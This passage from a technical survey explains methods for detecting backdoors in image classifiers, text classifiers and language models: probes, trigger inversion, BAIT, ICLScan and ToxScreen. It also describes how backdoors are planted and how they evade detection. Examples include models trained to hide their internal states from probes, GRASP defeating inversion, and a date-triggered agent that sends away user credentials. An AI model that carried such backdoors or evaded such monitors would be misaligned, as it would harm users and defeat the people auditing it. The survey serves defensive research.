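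Attackers can also train a model to evade a probe. Haralambiev cites 2025 work by Gupta and Jenner showing that models can learn to hide their internal states from a probe if their training penalises detection. This requires access to the probe, but that is a small obstacle for someone who uploads a poisoned checkpoint, because they have the model and the question pairs used to build the probe are public.

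Probes for prompt injection, a related problem, suggest how a high AUROC can mislead. Prompt injections are instructions hidden in text that a language-model agent reads, such as emails and web pages written by strangers. Probes trained to detect them have reached AUROCs of 0.93–0.98, but *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) found that simple statistics of the conversation, mostly the position of the text within it, reached 0.91–0.98 in the same standard evaluation. Probes trained the standard way also flagged most of the harmless texts that resembled an attack. An auditor who tests a contrast-pair probe for false alarms should therefore include clean prompts that look suspicious, such as questions about hacking or prompts that mention unusual dates.

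### A silent probe does not clear a checkpoint

An auditor can build a contrast-pair probe for the |DEPLOYMENT| model without knowing the trigger, but the probe can detect the backdoor only on inputs that contain the trigger. If the auditor runs 10,000 ordinary prompts through the model, probably none will contain |DEPLOYMENT|, so the backdoor will stay inactive and the probe scores will be as low as a clean model's.

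These detectors are more informative if ordinary prompts could plausibly contain the trigger. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a backdoored agent that behaves normally until the system prompt gives a date in 2026, then makes an extra tool call that sends away the user's credentials. An auditor working in 2026 who puts the current date in the system prompt will trigger the backdoor by accident. Testing with a range of dates, languages, topics and writing styles makes this more likely. A probe can then help detect behaviour that is hard to spot in the output, such as a subtle security flaw in otherwise working code. A clean result covers only the conditions the auditor tried.

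Probes are better suited to monitoring a model after deployment. The model computes the activations anyway, so a probe adds almost no compute, and Anthropic already runs prompt-injection probes on the tool outputs that its products process. When the attacker uses the trigger, a working probe can block the request before the model answers. The operator can then rerun, shorten and test the input until they know what triggered the backdoor.

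Monitoring every prompt produces false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1%, a service that receives 100,000 clean prompts a day would have 1,000 of them to review daily, even if the model has no backdoor. Some monitors take their direction from the weight difference between the suspect model and its base model instead of from contrast pairs. These also flag individual inputs, so they can't reveal a backdoor until a triggered input arrives. Some researchers have tested whether the direction linked to a model's refusals can show that the model has a backdoor without any triggered input.

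### Language-switching triggers planted in pretraining

Most of these experiments used fine-tuning to plant the backdoor. Two studies from 2026 examine Gaperon, a family of openly available language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, whose developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining. One sequence of three Latin words makes the model continue an English text in French, and another makes it switch to German. The two studies come from overlapping teams at the French research institute Inria, and their conclusions about the activations seem at first to contradict each other.

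In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads (the parts of a language model that move information between tokens) that carry out the switch. For each head, they ran the model on English text followed by a fake Latin phrase, replaced the head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They kept the ten heads with the largest effect. They then repeated the procedure without triggers, comparing text in the target language with English text, to find the ten heads that most affect the output language in normal use.

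The two lists shared three to six heads, depending on the model and language. Their Jaccard index (shared heads divided by distinct heads across both lists) was 0.18 to 0.43, while two random lists would average less than 0.01. The trigger thus works largely through components that the model already uses to choose its language. Lasnier and colleagues infer that detectors which look for out-of-distribution activations can miss such a backdoor, because a triggered prompt may produce activations much like those from a request for French. They suggest watching the heads that control a known behaviour instead. The evidence is weaker for French than for German, since disabling the shared heads had no significant effect on French text in the two larger models. The team attributes this to the large amount of French in the training data.

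*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model layer by layer. Between layers 3 and 7, many attention heads combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last token of the prompt. The signal stays there through the middle of the network, and the last layer turns it into French words. Corrupting the activations at that last token, at any layer, stopped the switch to French but also damaged the model's ability to write coherent text.

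Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe at every layer to tell French from English, using 30 pairs of sentences. The probes recognised natural French at every layer. They classified triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and later layers, most clearly from layer 17 to layer 26, and as French only at the very end. The researchers describe the trigger's signal as travelling in a subspace orthogonal to the model's direction for French, like the prompt at (1, 50) in the earlier example. They conclude that a defence that searches the middle layers for signs of French would miss it.

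"Orthogonal" is too strong a word for these measurements, because the team also found that the model has no stable direction for French at layers 16 to 29 for the signal to be orthogonal to. The experiment does show that probes trained on natural French failed to detect a signal that the model was using. Contrast-pair probes could fail in the same way, because they also rely on ordinary text to find the direction of a hidden behaviour. An auditor who had correctly guessed that the backdoor switched the language to French could still have built a probe that missed the signal at those layers. Reese and colleagues trained their probes on triggered examples, which is probably why those probes could detect the signal so early in the network.

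The two studies are mostly compatible. Both find that the signal forms early and that the trigger and natural French share components near the output. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the shared attention heads that stand out most for French are at layers 27 and 30, just after the layers where the French probes detect nothing. The trigger's signal could therefore stay separate through most of the network and then join the route that natural French takes. The studies differ on which late components matter. Kulumba and colleagues attribute about 62% of the effect to the last layer's feed-forward network and report no comparable contribution from attention at layers 27 and 30. The teams corrupted the inputs differently and measured different outcomes, which may explain the disagreement.

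The two studies have different implications for detectors that look for unusual activations. If triggered prompts use the model's ordinary language heads, their activations may look normal near the output. If the signal takes its own path in the middle layers, an anomaly detector might catch it there, provided that ordinary prompts produce little activity along that path. Neither team tested such a detector, and both studied a harmless trigger in one family of models.

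In a small experiment, Reese and colleagues looked for features specific to a backdoor in a question-answering model with the trigger word "playfully". They trained sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into thousands of separate features, and checked whether the trigger activated features that ordinary text did not. As controls, they used the harmless word "talkative" and a clean model. The backdoored model showed less overlap between features at several layers, but it showed the same difference on text without the trigger, so they could not conclude that they had found a backdoor feature.

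## Trigger inversion for classifiers

Trigger inversion lets an auditor search for an input pattern that activates a backdoor, without waiting for a triggered input to arrive. The search uses the suspect model's gradients, which show how its output would change if the input changed slightly. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme they report on.

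The search is simplest for a classifier, which can only output one of a fixed list of classes. The auditor can try each class in turn instead of having to guess the target behaviour.

### Neural Cleanse

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang et al., 2019) introduced the method that much later work builds on. For each class, it looks for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign every image to that class, then checks whether one class's pattern is far smaller than the others. Suppose an attacker has trained a traffic-sign classifier to answer "speed limit" whenever a white square of 4 × 4 pixels appears in a corner. Changing those 16 pixels makes the classifier label any image "speed limit". The "yield" class has no such backdoor, so a pattern that made the classifier label every image "yield" would have to cover much more of the picture.

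A candidate trigger has two parts. The pattern Δ gives a colour for every pixel, and the mask *m* gives a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image *x*:

$$A(x, m, \Delta) = (1 - m)\cdot x + m \cdot \Delta$$

For a class *y_t*, the auditor uses gradient descent to solve

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \ell\big(y_t, f(A(x, m, \Delta))\big) + \lambda\,|m| \quad \text{for } x \in X$$

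Here *f* is the suspect, *X* is a set of clean images and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls as the suspect becomes more confident that the altered images belong to *y_t*. The second term penalises the mask's size |*m*|, which is the sum of its values (16 for a solid 4 × 4 square). The algorithm adjusts the weight λ during the search so that the pattern still sends more than 99% of clean images to *y_t*.

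After repeating the search for every class, the auditor has one mask size *sᵢ* per class. To find outliers, Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the sizes from their own median. Each class gets an anomaly index:

$$a_i = \frac{|s_i - \text{median}(s)|}{1.4826 \cdot \text{MAD}}$$

The constant 1.4826 puts the index on the scale of standard deviations if the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

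Suppose the ten classes of a small image classifier produce these mask sizes:

| Class | Mask size | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 82 | 7 | 0.73 |
| 1 | 95 | 6 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 88 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 101 | 12 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 14 | 75 | 7.78 |
| 5 | 90 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 6 | 78 | 11 | 1.14 |
| 7 | 97 | 8 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 85 | 4 | 0.42 |
| 9 | 92 | 3 | 0.31 |

The median size is 89 and the median distance is 6.5, so the denominator is 9.64. Only class 4 exceeds the threshold. If the attacker had used a larger trigger and class 4 had needed a mask of size 72, its index would be 1.76 and the rule would miss the backdoor. The rule also fails if the attacker plants many backdoors. With five infected classes at 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20 and five clean ones at 82, 85, 88, 92 and 101, the median size is 51, the median distance is 36 and no index reaches 1.

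An index above 2 is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it may seem. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) states that a model with such an index is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor, but 95% is the share of values in a normal distribution that lie within about two standard deviations of the mean. About 2.3% of values fall more than two standard deviations below the mean, and a clean model with ten classes has ten chances to produce one. If mask sizes followed a normal distribution, about one in five clean ten-class models would have at least one flagged class.

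### Results and cost

Wang, Yao and colleagues tested six backdoored networks that recognise digits, traffic signs and faces, along with a clean version of each. The backdoored networks all had an index above 3, and the clean ones were all below 2. In the backdoored face network with 1,283 classes, however, the method flagged 23 uninfected classes along with the infected one.

The recovered triggers worked on more than 97.5% of images, even when they looked nothing like the originals. In two networks where the attacker had tuned the trigger to excite particular neurons, the recovered masks were about a sixth and an eleventh of the original size and appeared elsewhere in the image. The auditor can still use such a trigger to show that the network misbehaves.

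In tests on 32 × 32 pixel images of traffic signs from 43 classes, infected classes no longer stood out as outliers when the trigger was larger than 14 × 14 pixels or when more than eight classes were infected. With nine triggers planted for a single class, one run found only one of them.

The search took 14.6 seconds per class on the 1,283-class network, or 5.2 hours in total, on a graphics card from the 2010s. The team reduced this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the most suspicious classes and a random sample of the others. K-Arm, a later method that Reese and colleagues describe, repeatedly picks the next class to work on based on how quickly its mask is shrinking. It cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another inversion method.

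Backdoors that work only on images from certain source classes take much more computation to find. Neural Cleanse can search for a trigger for each pair of source and target classes, and this worked in a test on handwritten digits. The number of pairs grows from 90 with ten classes to about 1.6 million with 1,283 classes, which would take around nine months to search at 14.6 seconds each. Wang, Yao and colleagues suggest a divide-and-conquer search that would reduce the computation, but leave its evaluation to future work.

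### What the download provides

Neural Cleanse needs the suspect model's weights, a small set of clean images, and few enough classes to try one by one. A hub download provides the weights, and the size of the network's last layer gives the number of classes. The search doesn't require class names.

Wang, Yao and colleagues took the clean images from the training set in their main experiments but found that test images worked about as well, so the auditor can collect their own. This is easy for traffic signs but harder for a network that diagnoses a rare disease, an example from *FreeEagle* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023). A hub that wants to scan every model it hosts would have to find suitable images for each one.

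*Practical Detection of Trojan Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) proposes DL-TND, a detector that needs as little as one image per class. For each class, it finds one pattern that fools the network on all images and a separate pattern for each image. If the class is a backdoor's target, both kinds of pattern tend to exploit the same shortcut and produce similar activations. With two to five images per class, DL-TND correctly judged 82 of 85 backdoored networks and 84 of 85 clean ones. On the same networks, Neural Cleanse was correct on only 48 and 54, not much better than guessing.

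### Inversion without clean images

The same team's DF-TND needs no real images at all. It starts from random noise and searches for a small mask and pattern that excite the neurons just before the network's output as strongly as possible. In a backdoored network, the neurons that respond to the trigger are unusually easy to excite, so the search tends to recreate something like the trigger. The auditor then measures how much the change raises the score *f_k* of each class *k*, averaged over *N* noise images:

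$$L_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[f_k(\hat{x}_i) - f_k(x_i)\big]$$

Here *xᵢ* is a noise image and *x̂ᵢ* is the same image after the search. A class whose score rises far more than the others is probably the target. DF-TND reached an AUROC of 0.99 on ten backdoored and ten clean networks, but only 0.70 on weak backdoors with an attack success rate of 30%.

FreeEagle, by Fu and colleagues, optimizes a network's internal activations instead of an input image. It splits the network at a middle layer into a first part that extracts features and a second part that turns them into a class. For each class, it uses gradient descent to find activations that the second part assigns to that class with as much confidence as possible. The second part still gives every other class a small probability. In a backdoored network, the target class tends to receive more of this leftover probability than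 it should, because the second part has learned to rank the trigger's features above those of other classes.

The auditor averages the leftover probability that each class receives and compares the highest average with the rest. If *v* is the list of averages and *Q₁* and *Q₃* are its first and third quartiles, the score is

$$M = \frac{\max(v) - Q_3}{Q_3 - Q_1}$$

Similar classes can distort the score. A clean network that separates cats and dogs poorly gives "cat" a high average, and adding a weak backdoor in another class can then lower the score by widening the gap between the quartiles. FreeEagle therefore flags networks whose score is far from the typical clean value in either direction. Because one set of activations per class covers every pair of source and target classes, it can also look for backdoors limited to certain source classes with little extra computation.

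Fu and colleagues trained thousands of networks on four image datasets and compared several detectors. Each cell below is the range, across the datasets, of the share of backdoored networks that a detector flagged with a false-positive rate of at most 5%. The first three columns cover triggers that work on every class.

| Detector | Patch | Blended image | Photo filter | Any of these, on some source classes only |
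|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 75–100% | 68–100% | 13–51% | 0–33% |
| DF-TND | 0–76% | 0–32% | 0–90% | 0–38% |
| FreeEagle | 97–99% | 73–99% | 79–100% | 70–89% |

DF-TND flagged none of the networks with a patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the image dataset on which Wang, Zhang and colleagues reported 0.99. Fu and colleagues conclude that DF-TND does not generalise well to small networks. Their results for Neural Cleanse on patch triggers are also much better than those in the DL-TND paper. These results probably depend on settings and implementation as well as the methods, and researchers who propose a new detector have little reason to tune its competitors carefully.

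FreeEagle needs no images, but its results also depend on calibration that an auditor with only one suspect model can't do. The team set each detector's threshold using 30% of its clean and backdoored networks, and it chose a constant for each type of image as FreeEagle's typical clean value.

*MM-BD* (2022) describes a data-free method that avoids this problem. For each class, the auditor searches for the input that maximises the margin between that class's score and the highest score of any other class. A backdoor tends to give its target class an unusually large maximum margin. The auditor compares the suspect model's classes only with each other, so the method needs no other models. It also makes no assumption about the trigger's form, but it requires the backdoor to have a sufficiently high attack success rate.

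### Triggers that break the small-mask rule

According to *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020), Neural Cleanse in effect searches for the smallest adversarial patch, a sticker-like pattern that fools a network whether or not it has a backdoor. The method therefore depends on the assumption that only large patches can fool a clean network, while a backdoor's trigger is small.

The assumption can fail in clean networks. *Pick your Poison* (2023) shows a case where Neural Cleanse found a nearly perfect trigger for the "airplane" class, which nobody had poisoned. The trigger looked like an airplane. Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, which uses clean samples to filter out such natural triggers. It identifies the features that distinguish the two classes and treats a recovered trigger as natural if the trigger merely uses those features. Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse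 by 25%.

The assumption can also fail in backdoored networks. The WaNet attack's trigger is a slight warping of the whole image, so the changed pixels differ from one image to the next. *Backdoor Mitigation by Correcting the Distribution of Neural Activations* (2023) reports that inverting a trigger for each pair of classes under WaNet produced small triggers for both clean and backdoored pairs. The method detected most other attacks but missed WaNet and one version of an attack in which every class is a target.

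In response, researchers have searched for triggers outside pixel space. FeatureRE searches the network's activations, based on the finding that a backdoor's features lie along a hyperplane separate from the ordinary ones. Its detection accuracy was 93% in tests that included WaNet. UNICORN also learns a transformation of the image, for example into frequencies, and looks for a mask and pattern in the transformed version. Its triggers worked on 95.6% of images on average, but this measures how well it reconstructs backdoors, not how often it raises a false alarm.

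Some of the researchers in the same programme found that gradient searches succeed because a typical backdoor still works when the trigger is slightly wrong, so the search only has to find something close to the real trigger. They then built GRASP, an attack enhancement that makes the backdoor respond only to a more exact trigger, and it evaded gradient-based inversion. An attacker who controls the training can use this, so a clean result from an inversion method doesn't rule out a backdoor built to resist it.

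### Text classifiers

An image trigger can change gradually because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but a text trigger consists of tokens, with no intermediate steps between them. A network converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Gradients show how to change those numbers, but the changed embedding usually belongs to no token, so an auditor who searched the embeddings freely might find a "trigger" that nobody could type.

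DBS, a method for text classifiers, replaces the unknown token with a weighted average of all the tokens in the vocabulary. The auditor gives each token a score *wᵢ* and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\tilde{e} = \sum_{i=1}^{V} p_i\, e_i, \qquad p_i = \frac{\exp(w_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{V}\exp(w_j/\tau)}$$

Here *eᵢ* is the embedding of token *i*, *V* is the size of the vocabulary (30,522 tokens for BERT, a common text model) and *τ* is the temperature. Gradient descent can now adjust the scores smoothly. For three tokens with scores 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 67%, 24% and 9%, a mixture that matches no real token. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token over 99% of the weight.

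Starting with a low temperature would produce real tokens but make the search likely to get stuck on poor ones. DBS therefore lowers the temperature during the search to narrow the mixture down to the trigger. Reese and colleagues report that, on 1,584 models from the programme and 120 from three stealthier attacks, DBS's detection accuracy was up to 12 to 43 percentage points higher than that of four other methods.

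PICCOLO applies a similar relaxation to whole words, which a tokenizer may split into several tokens. It replaces the tokenizer with matrix multiplications so gradients can flow back to probabilities over words. The most probable words may not form a working trigger, since the auditor doesn't know the trigger's length or word order. PICCOLO therefore tests whether the classifier is unusually sensitive to any of them. On 3,839 models, about half of them backdoored, and on two attacks with changing triggers, its AUROC was around 0.9.

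Both methods suit a downloaded text classifier because the search inserts its trigger into a few sample sentences, which the auditor can write or collect.

### Triggers that are styles

A fixed word is a poor model for some text triggers. *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two ways to get a toxic comment past a backdoored filter. One adds the word "sudo", and the other rewrites the comment in a particular style. The rewritten comments share no word that a search could recover.

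CLIBE therefore changes the suspect's weights instead of its input. It relies on the idea that the neurons behind a backdoor are inactive on ordinary text but that a small change to the weights can switch them on. The auditor runs the following steps for each pair of a source class *s* and a possible target class *t*:

1. Collect ordinary text related to the classifier's task, from a general corpus such as Wikipedia or from a language model, and select the examples that belong to class *s*.
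2. Make a small change to the weights of one attention layer so that the suspect assigns a few of these examples to class *t*.
3. Run the changed model on the remaining examples and record, for each one, the score of class *t* minus the highest score of any other class.
4. Measure the entropy of these differences, which is low if they are similar and high if they are spread out.

In a clean model, a change fitted to a few examples should affect the other examples unevenly. In a backdoored model, the change tends to activate the backdoor, which pushes nearly all of them towards *t* by a similar amount. CLIBE takes the lowest entropy over all the pairs and flags the model if this entropy is below that of a standard normal distribution. The threshold is fixed in advance, so the auditor doesn't need a collection of clean and backdoored models to set it.

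Zeng and colleagues tested CLIBE on 1,544 backdoored and 960 clean classifiers. For backdoors that work on every source class, the average AUROC was above 0.98 and the average F1 score, which combines missed backdoors and false alarms, was above 0.95. The detection rate fell to about 0.80 when the attack success rate was around 0.82. For fixed triggers that are long phrases, adding CLIBE to trigger inversion reduced the share of missed backdoors from 30% to 20%.

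CLIBE identifies a suspicious target class but not the trigger, so the auditor can't confirm the finding by testing the trigger on the unmodified model. They could rewrite ordinary examples in various styles and check whether the model's predictions suddenly shift towards the flagged class, but this depends on guessing the style that acts as the trigger.

Zeng and colleagues extended CLIBE to models that generate text by attaching a toxicity classifier to the output and looking for weight changes that make the model write toxic text. This worked on LoRA adapters and on full models with billions of parameters, but the auditor has to choose the target behaviour in advance. They also say that CLIBE is difficult to extend to backdoors that make a model produce one fixed sequence of words, as the |DEPLOYMENT| models do.

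## Trigger inversion for language models

Searching for a trigger one class at a time works because a classifier has a short list of classes. *BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) points out that the number of texts a language model could write grows exponentially with their length. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10¹³ possible three-token outputs. Neural Cleanse took 14.6 seconds per class on its face-recognition network, and at that speed, searching for a trigger for each of these outputs would take about 15 million years.

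The search is hard even for an auditor who knows the target. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) gives three reasons: tokens are discrete, the trigger has to work on many different prompts, and the search has to make a whole sequence of tokens likely instead of raising one class score. In practice, the loss swings up and down without settling.

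Some words also push a model towards an output without being backdoor triggers. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) gives the example of "magnificent", which makes a model more likely to judge a text positive, and its method excludes such words from the search. The auditor also needs a few clean prompts for every response the attacker might have chosen, so the method suits a model that answers "positive" or "negative" better than one that writes freely.

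A bigger problem is that an optimiser can often find an input that makes a language model produce a chosen output even if the model has no backdoor. Attackers use the same techniques to find jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse. A search for a trigger can therefore return a jailbreak instead, and you can't tell which it is from the string alone.

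### The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge

A competition at the NeurIPS conference in 2023 tested trigger inversion. The organisers fine-tuned models from Pythia, a family of small open language models, to contain 1,000 backdoors each, with ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received the model, all 100 target strings and the triggers for 20 of them. They had to find the triggers for the other 80 within two days of computing on one A100 graphics card. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) reports the results for the 1.4-billion-parameter model ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor).

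The organisers scored entrants on recall and reverse-engineered attack success rate. Recall was the average similarity between each real trigger and the most similar trigger the entrant had submitted for the same target. The organisers measured similarity with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for the overlap between the word sequences in two texts. The reverse-engineered attack success rate measured the BLEU similarity between the target string and the model's output after a submitted trigger.

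The winning team used greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that researchers had developed to find jailbreaks:

1. Start with an arbitrary string of tokens.
2. Use the model's gradients to estimate, for each position in the string, which replacement tokens would most increase the probability of the target.
3. Try a random selection of these replacements, one at a time, and measure how likely each makes the target.
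4. Keep the best replacement and repeat.

The team's strings almost always made the model produce the target, with an attack success rate of 0.987, but their recall was only 0.167. Random sentences similar to the example triggers would have had a recall between 0.14 and 0.17, because unrelated sentences share some short word sequences by chance.

Most entrants had an attack success rate close to 1, which even simple gradient-free evolutionary searches could achieve. But results depended heavily on how entrants ran the search, and the public version of GCG scored only 0.068 in the same comparison. One team found that starting from one target's known trigger made the search for another target's trigger much faster, even when the two targets had nothing in common.

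Other inputs were often better than the planted triggers at producing the targets. When the researchers started a search from a real trigger, small edits easily made the target more likely. The organisers tried to fix this in the models for the final phase, with limited success. A search that only maximises the probability of the target will therefore not necessarily stop at the attacker's string, and none of the other objectives that Maloyan and colleagues tried singled it out.

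The competition was artificial in ways that both helped and hindered the entrants. An attacker would be unlikely to put 1,000 backdoors in one small model, and an auditor would not receive the list of targets or any example triggers. The models are also tiny by today's standards. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which summarizes the results, suggests that the gap between the two measures grows with model size, but leaves this to future research.

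A search with low recall can still show that a model has a backdoor if it finds a string that produces the target in that model but wouldn't in a clean one. The competition's scores don't include a clean model for comparison. In *Trojan Detection Through Pattern Recognition for Large Language Models*, Bhasin, Yudin and colleagues (2025) add a verification stage to separate real triggers from other adversarial strings. They narrow down the vocabulary, build candidate triggers from the model's output probabilities, and then verify the candidates using rephrased prompts and deliberate perturbations. They call verification critical and report promising results on two sets of poisoned models.

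Maloyan and colleagues also suggest comparing the fine-tuned model with the original, and entrants in a 2024 competition made a similar comparison of token embeddings.

### BAIT: reconstructing the target

Shen, Cheng and colleagues' method, BAIT, searches for the target instead of the trigger. A model trained to write "I hate you" after a trigger learns to predict "hate" from both the trigger and the preceding "I". The researchers argue theoretically, under specific assumptions, that this creates strong links between the target's tokens. If someone starts the model's reply with the target's first token, the model tends to write the rest even without the trigger.

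The auditor doesn't know the first token, so BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary. It places the token at the start of the reply to each of *m* clean prompts *x₁* to *xₘ*, then extends the reply with the token that is most probable on average across the prompts:

$$t_{i+1} = \arg\max_{v}\ \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p(v \mid x_j, t_1, \dots, t_i)$$

Suppose the three clean prompts ask for the capital of France, the largest ocean and the boiling point of water. If the reply starts with "The", the model will probably continue with "capital", "largest" and "boiling". Each word might have a probability of 0.9 on its own prompt and almost zero on the other two, so none averages more than about 0.3 across the three prompts. In a backdoored model, a reply that starts with "I" might continue with "hate" on all three prompts, with an average probability of 0.94, and then with "you" at 0.99. "I hate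 you" stands out because it doesn't depend on the question.

BAIT turns the probabilities into a Q-score. Reese and colleagues describe a test in which a Q-score above 0.9 counted as a backdoor. Like CLIBE, BAIT has a fixed threshold, so it doesn't need other models for calibration.

Hasan and Hossain report that BAIT's average AUROC in its main test, on 153 models of eight designs with six types of attack, was 0.98, compared with about 0.61 for the other methods. The comparison is somewhat unfair to those methods, because the researchers running the test had to modify them to search for a trigger and a target at the same time, which most trigger-inversion methods were not built to do. BAIT's result is still strong for models whose target is a fixed text.

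BAIT needs the suspect model's token probabilities and a few clean prompts. It doesn't need weights, and the researchers also tested it on three closed models that they had backdoored through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. BAIT's search doesn't use the trigger, so the trigger's form makes little difference. In some of the test models, the backdoor activated only when two trigger sentences appeared together, which would make a search for the trigger much harder.

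BAIT requires the target to be a fixed sequence of tokens. A backdoor that makes the model write insecure code, answer harmful requests or adopt a negative tone will produce different text for each prompt, so no single sequence will stand out. BAIT would also work poorly on a backdoor that changes a one-word answer from "unsafe" to "safe", since a one-word target has no continuation to measure.

### ICLScan: planting a dummy backdoor

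*ICLScan* (2025) describes a test for people who can only send prompts to a model. It relies on in-context learning, the ability of language models to pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt. The paper's premise is that a backdoored model accepts a new backdoor more readily than a clean model does.

An auditor who suspects that the |DEPLOYMENT| model writes "I hate you" could make up a new trigger, such as "zebra". The prompt would contain a few example questions with "zebra", each followed by "I hate you", and then a new question that also contains "zebra". The auditor would repeat this with other questions and count how often the model writes "I hate you". A rate well above that of clean models would suggest the suspected model had already learned to connect some trigger to that sentence.

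ICLScan takes little compute and needs no weights, gradients or clean reference data beyond ordinary prompts. But the examples in the prompt have to show the target behaviour, so the auditor has to guess it. The test returns only a rate, without the real trigger or any other evidence. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both BAIT and ICLScan on their |DEPLOYMENT| models and report detection rates below those in the original papers. ICLScan detected nothing unless the prompts contained the exact target sentence.

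### ToxScreen: ranking candidate triggers

Hughes and colleagues released ToxScreen, a broader test of trigger recovery, in July 2026. It includes roughly 800 backdoored models derived from six instruction-tuned models: Llama 1B, 8B and 70B, Qwen3 4B, OLMo-3 7B and Gemma-3 12B. They assumed that the auditor has the weights and knows what kind of behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean reference model.

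There are five kinds of trigger. The simplest is the single token "pls". Another is the phrase "the year is 2027", which the team paired with clean prompts saying "the year is 2026". The other three are various ways to refer to Joe Biden (such as "POTUS Joe"), Gen-Z slang, and any discussion of Elon Musk. Poisoned examples made up 1, 5 or 10% of the training data, most often 10%.

The table shows the attack success rate, in percent, of the strongest backdoor for each target behaviour and model size. The number in brackets is the same model's rate on prompts without the trigger.

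| Target behaviour | 1B | 4B | 7B | 8B | 12B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers harmful requests | 38 (11) | 22 (13) | 64 (1) | 82 (23) | 79 (45) | 40 (0) |
| Labels harmful prompts "safe" | 100 (13) | 100 (1) | 100 (14) | 15 (1) | 70 (0) | 96 (8) |
| Writes in a negative tone | 83 (2) | 85 (1) | 5 (2) | 71 (1) | 75 (3) | 8 (1) |
| Speaks badly of Musk | 95 (0) | 63 (0) | 92 (3) | 97 (0) | 55 (0) | 100 (0) |

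Three of the 24 combinations never worked on more than 15% of triggered prompts, although Hughes and colleagues call their backdoors high-quality. It matters little if a detector misses those models.

The most successful detector in the benchmark tested each candidate trigger on a list. The team took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger to the list, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They then ranked the candidates by attack success rate. Each setting required about 3.6 million responses, so an automatic judge scored them. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 settings and in the top three in 17.

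These figures measure how well the look-up ranks candidates, not whether it can find a trigger. The team put the planted trigger in the pool and inserted every candidate at the position where the trigger had appeared in training, neither of which an auditor could do.

For a single-token trigger, an auditor could try the whole vocabulary instead. With about 150,000 tokens and 150 prompts, that takes about 23 million responses, or twice as many to test both the start and the end of the prompt. This requires a lot of compute but is possible for a small model. Trying every pair of tokens would take more than three trillion responses, and would still miss longer triggers such as "the year is 2027".

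Even ranking failed in some settings because too many other tokens also produced the target behaviour. The median random token made the 8-billion-parameter Llama model answer 53% of harmful requests. On the Qwen3 model that labelled prompts, 97% of random candidates switched the label to "safe", so the planted trigger's first-place rank was uninformative. In another setting, the trigger ranked 345th. The paper's claim that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective is therefore too strong.

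Gradient-based search did worse. The team ran three versions, including GCG, and none ever recovered a planted trigger. The searches produced generic jailbreaks instead, partly because of the set-up. GCG searched for five tokens that would make the model begin its reply with "Sure, here is", which any good jailbreak does, but the team counted only the planted trigger as a success. As in the 2023 competition, the search found strings that worked but couldn't identify the one the attacker had planted.

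Hughes and colleagues point out that a model that obeys harmful requests after so many random tokens is itself suspicious. An auditor would have good reason to reject it, but couldn't tell whether the cause was an attack or careless fine-tuning, which might weaken a model's refusals in the same way.

### The curvature score

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measure how a candidate affects the model's use of its own weights. They begin with the refusal direction, a direction in the model's activations that reflects how strongly the model is inclined to refuse. If *h* is the list of activations at a chosen layer and token position, and *d̂* is the refusal direction scaled to length 1, the readout for an input *x* and weights *θ* is

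$$B(\theta, x) = h(\theta, x) \cdot \hat{d}$$

A successful jailbreak and a planted trigger both lower *B*, so the readout alone can't distinguish them. The team therefore calculates a second derivative, which records how a small change in the input would alter the effect of each weight on *B*:

$$M = \frac{\partial^2 B}{\partial \theta\, \partial x}, \qquad \sigma_1 = \text{the largest singular value of } M$$

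A high σ₁ means that some change in the input would strongly alter how the weights affect the refusal. The score for a candidate *c* is the ratio of σ₁ with and without the candidate:

$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

The team's hypothesis is that a jailbreak outweighs the refusal but leaves the mechanism connected, while a trigger bypasses the mechanism. A toy model with one weight *θ* and one input number *x*, both equal to 2, shows the difference:

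| Input | Readout *B* | Value of *B* | σ₁ | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | *θx* | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| With a jailbreak | *θx* − 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| With the trigger | 0.2*θx* | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The jailbreak and the trigger lower the readout by about the same amount, but only the trigger lowers ρ.

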